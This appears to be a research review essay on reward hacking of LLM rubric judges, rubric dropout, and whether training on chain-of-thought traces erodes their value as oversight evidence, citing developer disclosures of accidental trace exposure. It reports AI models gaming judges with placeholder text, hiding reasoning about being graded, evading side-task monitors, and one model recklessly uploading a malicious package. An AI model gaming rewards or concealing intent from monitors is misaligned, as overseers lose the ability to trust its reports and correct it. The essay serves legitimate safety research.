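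For the main test, eleven models each wrote rubrics for 150 tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answer. A rubric failed if this answer scored at least as high as the honest answer and violated the certificate. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on these harder tasks, so they can be graded properly.

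The failure rate depends heavily on which model checks for violations. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, it was 33% when Opus 5 checked, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT-5.6 model. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence helped only partly. For Opus 5, the failure rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Qin and colleagues did not train a policy on these rubrics. Their attacker read the rubric before answering, while a policy normally has to discover what scores well by trial and error. One strange criterion on one question would have little effect on training. But if many rubrics reward a definite answer regardless of the evidence, the policy will learn to give definite answers.

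### Two judges, one policy

Researchers can detect hacking during real training by comparing the training judge's scores with gold scores from a stronger judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout*, where they trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Every 20 steps, both judges graded each Qwen3 model's answers to questions from separate tests.

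With the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the gold score rose to a peak of 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell more than 21 points from its peak. Overoptimisation curves for learned reward models show the same rise and fall.

The size of the gap on its own proves little, because the gold judge may just be stricter. To see what a *growing* gap means, write each judge's average score at step $t$ as the true quality plus an error. The true quality cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

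$$P(t) - G(t) = e_P(t) - e_G(t).$$

If both errors are constant, so is the gap. A constant bias in either judge therefore can't make the two curves diverge.

A bias that isn't constant can widen the gap between the two judges' scores without any hacking. Suppose the gold judge always gives half the credit that a response deserves, while the training judge is exactly right. If true quality rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.4. But both scores would rise, so the fall in the gold score is better evidence of hacking than the growing gap. The gold score could also fall without hacking if the gold judge became unfairly harsh towards the policy's new style, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also looked at the responses, and found that those from late in training were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists.

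### Rubric dropout

Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. With 30 criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, the reward uses about 15 of them. All responses to a question are graded on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare the responses. A trick that satisfies one criterion then no longer raises the reward at every step.

The table shows gold scores averaged over steps 400 to 600, along with the highest score that each model reached without dropout.

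| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medical | 27.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

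Dropout usually helped, but mostly by slowing the decline rather than preventing it. On science, the 8B model's gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without. In every row, stopping at the peak without dropout would have been better than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when using a gold judge to find the peak is too expensive.

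Nearly all of these figures come from single runs. The exception is the 4B medical model, which the researchers trained twice with 50% dropout. The second run scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout, so the three-point gain in the table may be luck. The science gains for the 8B model are large enough to take more seriously.

Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing, 50% dropout removes all three only about one time in eight, and otherwise the trick still raises the reward. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria and drops them together. It raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain is relative to that weak second run.

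Neither version removes the incentive to cheat. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping half the criteria halves a response's expected advantage without changing its sign. Dropout also adds noise, and adds the most to responses whose lead comes from a single criterion. Dropout should therefore work better against a trick aimed at one criterion than against a claim like "The response meets the rubric criteria", which may fool the judge on whichever criteria remain.

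### If both judges share a blind spot

A gold judge can only expose the training judge's errors if it doesn't share them. Suppose true quality falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while the policy learns a style that both judges overrate by 0.3. Both judges' scores rise from 0.6 to 0.7, and the gap between them stays at zero. The researchers would see steady improvement, and dropout would look unnecessary.

Using judges from different companies makes this less likely, but the study by Ocampo and colleagues, in which two developers' models gave similar rankings, suggests it doesn't rule it out. Two judges that use the same rubric also share its mistakes. If both had graded the ivermectin answer by the faulty rubric, both could have given "0.0%" full marks, and the stronger judge might have followed the rubric more exactly. To catch this kind of error, someone would have to grade a sample of the policy's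 answers against the evidence, without the rubric.

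## Developers' practice and argument: training on reasoning that people also read as evidence

During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Its developer, Anthropic, read the reasoning trace to find out why. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The company judged that the model had acted recklessly and tended to disregard or misread evidence.

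That judgement relies partly on the model having written what it thought. If training had rewarded traces for sounding innocent, the remark about a simulation would be much weaker evidence, because a model that knew the target was real might have written it too. Rewarding reasoning traces therefore makes them less reliable as evidence, a problem that rewarding answers mostly avoids. The problem is small for a mathematics model whose motives nobody needs to know, and most training experiments so far have used such models. It could be large for a general-purpose agent. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising visible signs of misconduct in traces can remove the signs without stopping the misconduct.

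### Why traces are evidence at all

In a position paper by about 40 researchers from the leading AI companies and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect traces to be informative. ("Chain of thought", or CoT, is another name for the trace, and "monitorability" is how well a reader can use it to spot misbehaviour.)

The first reason is necessity. In nearly all leading models, information only moves up through the layers, so to use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write a token and then read it. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace. The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to.

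Rewarding traces probably threatens a model's propensity to reason openly more than its need to. A model that needs to write out its working on a hard problem will still have to write something, but it can easily stop mentioning why it wants the result. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes the same prediction.

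### The case for leaving traces alone

Korbak and colleagues list direct supervision of traces as one of several threats to monitorability. Their examples include rewards for shorter traces, valid steps and a particular style, so length penalties, step scores and the Thinking Reward Model would all count as direct supervision.

OpenAI drew a firmer conclusion from its 2025 finding, recommending that developers not put strong optimisation pressure directly on frontier models' reasoning traces until someone finds a way to do it without teaching the models to hide their intent. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the recommendation in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

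Korbak and colleagues do not ask for a ban on supervising reasoning traces. They think this might make models reason more safely and might help with tasks that are hard to evaluate, which would include philosophy and strategy. They would accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

The case for not rewarding traces is also weaker if unrewarded traces are uninformative anyway. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to decide loan applications by a simple bias, such as approving every Canadian. The model based its decisions on nationality but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) finds that training models on the accuracy of their answers about images often makes their traces less faithful.

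Keeping traces out of the reward does not remove all the training pressure on them. A model uses the same weights to produce its trace and its answer, so training it to give agreeable answers can also make its traces more agreeable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that this spillover has affected Anthropic's models more than any accidental reward on their traces.

For questions with no answer key, a developer can partly avoid the problem by having the model set out its argument in the answer and grading only that argument. The Qwen judge trained on LMCA would suit this well, since it rates finished critiques. Spillover would still put some pressure on the reasoning trace, but much less directly.

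### Training on traces sparingly

Some alignment researchers would accept a small amount of training on traces. They argue that rewarding outputs gives developers little control over the process that produces them. The trace is at least partly that process, so changing the trace might change why a model acts as it does. These researchers would train on traces only in a few domains and early in training, when the model understands less about its situation. They would limit it to important properties, such as the goals a model reasons from, although others in the same debate would also use it to keep traces readable. They prefer reinforcing reasoning that the model already sometimes produces to rewriting its traces and training on the result.

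These precautions are sensible, but they rest on argument rather than on experiments that compare early training with late. Early pressure also may not stay small. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The oldest of these had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their traces, so a modest reward can influence models several generations later.

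### Rewarding what helps a reader

Another group of researchers would reward the properties that make a trace useful as evidence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a judge model to score two such properties: *legibility*, whether a person can follow the trace, and *coverage*, whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The paper offers these scores as an easy way to track monitorability, not as rewards. A model rewarded for coverage could add plausible reasons that it never used.

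Researchers have tried this approach by rewarding causal importance and sufficiency, with mixed results. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) rewarded traces that other models could follow, which is close to rewarding sufficiency. The traces became more faithful by several measures, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. But the faithfulness reward conflicted with the reward for correct answers. When the researchers simply added the two rewards together, the rewards seemed to cancel out and the model learned little.

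The study of image models used a gate instead, giving credit only when the answer was correct and the trace supported it. The model learned shortcuts rather than learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid. The Thinking Reward Model's gate worked much better in mathematics, which suggests that a gate alone isn't enough to make training work. The gate must also use a score that the policy can't satisfy through shortcuts.

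### Deliberative credit assignment

*Deliberative Credit Assignment* proposes a way to encourage faithful reasoning without scoring faithfulness. An ordinary check of the answer first determines whether the model earns a reward. A second model, the reviewer, then reads the trace and identifies the steps that contributed to the answer. In one version, only the tokens in those steps receive the reward. In the other, the reviewer removes the useless steps and the first model trains on the edited trace.

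The reviewer can't see the model's internal activity, so it can assign credit accurately only when the trace shows how the model really reached its answer. The post argues that faithful reasoners will therefore learn faster and that training will favour them over time.

Nobody has tested this. The post calls the idea theoretical and describes a plan to start with mathematical word problems. I expect trouble with the central step.

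The algorithm reinforces text that earned a reward, whether or not that text makes later learning more efficient. Suppose two traces reach the right answer. One honestly shows how the model found it, and the other is a tidy derivation built around a remembered answer. Both earn the reward, and the reviewer will find useful-looking steps in both, so training reinforces both. The process would favor models that learn faster only if the developer compared whole training runs and kept the best.

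The post also claims that the model can't gain from fooling the reviewer, because the reviewer only divides up a fixed reward. But if every approved token receives the same reward, a trace with 300 approved tokens receives three times as much as one with 100. Even with a fixed total, the reviewer's approvals determine which text becomes more likely, so steps that only look useful can become more common.

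The editing version could make traces less faithful. In the post's example, a trace has steps A, B and C, and B turns out to be irrelevant. The edited trace includes the claim that the finding of step A shows approach B can be ignored, so the model would learn to state a reason it never had.

### When is it worth training on a measure?

Training on a measure usually makes it less informative, but it may also produce better models. Bayes' rule shows how to weigh the two. If a model either reasons soundly or only appears to, then after it passes a test,

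$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsound})}.$$

Training on the test can raise the first factor on the right while it lowers the second.

Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce a sound model. Measures A and B each pass 90% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones, and their errors are independent. The developer either holds out both measures or trains on A until every model passes it. Training on A might also weaken B, so that B passes 60% of unsound models.

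| What happens to measure A | Sound models before testing | Models that pass B | Sound models among those that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Trained on; models improve, B unaffected | 80% | 78% | 92% |
| Trained on; models improve, B weakened | 80% | 84% | 86% |
| Trained on; no improvement, B unaffected | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Trained on; no improvement, B weakened | 50% | 75% | 60% |

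Training on A is worthwhile here if it raises the share of sound models above 75% without affecting B. If it weakens B, the share has to exceed 86%. The developer can't easily tell which case applies, because a real improvement raises B's pass rate from 60% to 78%, and the rate can rise to 75% with no improvement.

The budget also matters, because holding out both measures means discarding 55% of the runs, which few companies could afford with their largest models. A developer that can pay for only one run, and will release the model whatever the tests show, should care only about the first column of figures. However, people still read traces after release whenever a model does something strange, so traces remain useful as evidence.

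A reasoning score and a person reading for motives both rely on the same text, so training on the score is especially likely to weaken the person's reading as evidence. Better held-out measures would use something other than the reasoning trace, such as the accuracy of forecasts or blind expert ratings of the answers. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) follows a related rule. It trains on one faithfulness measure at a time and leaves that measure out when averaging the gains on similar ones.

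Anthropic describes a three-part system for its alignment work. It holds out its training monitors, audits and deployment monitoring as a final test. When these reveal a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that recreates it and use that evaluation to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. This is a good design, but the separation is never complete because each fix still responds to something the final test revealed. The separation can also fail in practice. Anthropic had a Claude model review its August 2026 risk report, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review noted that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

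### What developers report

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that they avoid training on traces, and both have done it by accident.

In December, Anthropic (2025) added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on the model's tests, saying it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. The practice was less consistent than this suggests. Redwood reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of an earlier model, Opus 4, to oversight during training, apparently because its priorities about avoiding this were unclear.

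In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office work, the use of graphical interfaces, and some science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had also deliberately given filters access to traces when choosing some of the older transcripts that Mythos Preview learned from.

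The August risk report gave new estimates, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes:

| Model | Training episodes with exposed traces |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic later trained on. The new estimates may still be too low. Anthropic says it had previously believed almost all the leaks were fixed, but then found more.

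On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic believes that the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's traces, but sees no evidence that they became less faithful. In the April report's test of whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate with long traces rose from about 0% to 3.8%. The report also found that replacing the model's traces with paraphrases did not reduce its accuracy in mathematics, so it wasn't relying on a private code there. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, which could by itself explain the higher success rate on the side task. Only a second training run without the exposure could separate the two causes.

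Later system cards add to the concern but don't identify a cause. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded and doesn't always write this down. The September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best of the models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in their traces. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

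OpenAI's record is similar. In 2026, OpenAI described an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to traces, and said it would report how well its models can control their traces, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It later built a system to detect accidental grading of traces, scanned past training runs, and found that some graders had been able to read the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

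OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably minimal. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the company's own measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### What outsiders could check

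OpenAI showed a draft of these findings to Redwood, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI. According to the review, the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is that seeing the reasoning trace could change a small share of grades without being detected. OpenAI compared graders that could see the traces with graders that couldn't, and the two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions. If two such blind graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison would not detect an effect that changed 1% of grades.

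Redwood gives a hypothetical example in which the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks it down only in those. Since 1.5% of all trajectories were affected, that is about one in 67,000. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without changing the overall measure of monitorability. Redwood considers it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training suppressed such remarks.

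OpenAI also ran experiments in which graders put pressure on reasoning traces. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than it did in any released model. The properties OpenAI examined didn't change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but points out that a rare admission might disappear much faster than, say, a general tone of uncertainty.

Redwood had to rely on what OpenAI chose to share, and says the published evidence would not convince someone who suspected selective reporting. The outside evaluator METR had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning, but used them to assess the model's research abilities. METR judged the model to be below expert level on one of the tests, LMCA.

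Finding accidental exposure is easier than measuring its effects. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. This would almost certainly find at least one case at an exposure rate of 8%, but only 18% of the time at Opus 4.6's rate of 0.2%. According to a report carried by Webull, Anthropic aims to get below 0.1%, where 100 samples would miss the problem at least nine times in ten. Redwood also suggests a test that works better at such low rates, in which a program changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes by more than its usual noise.
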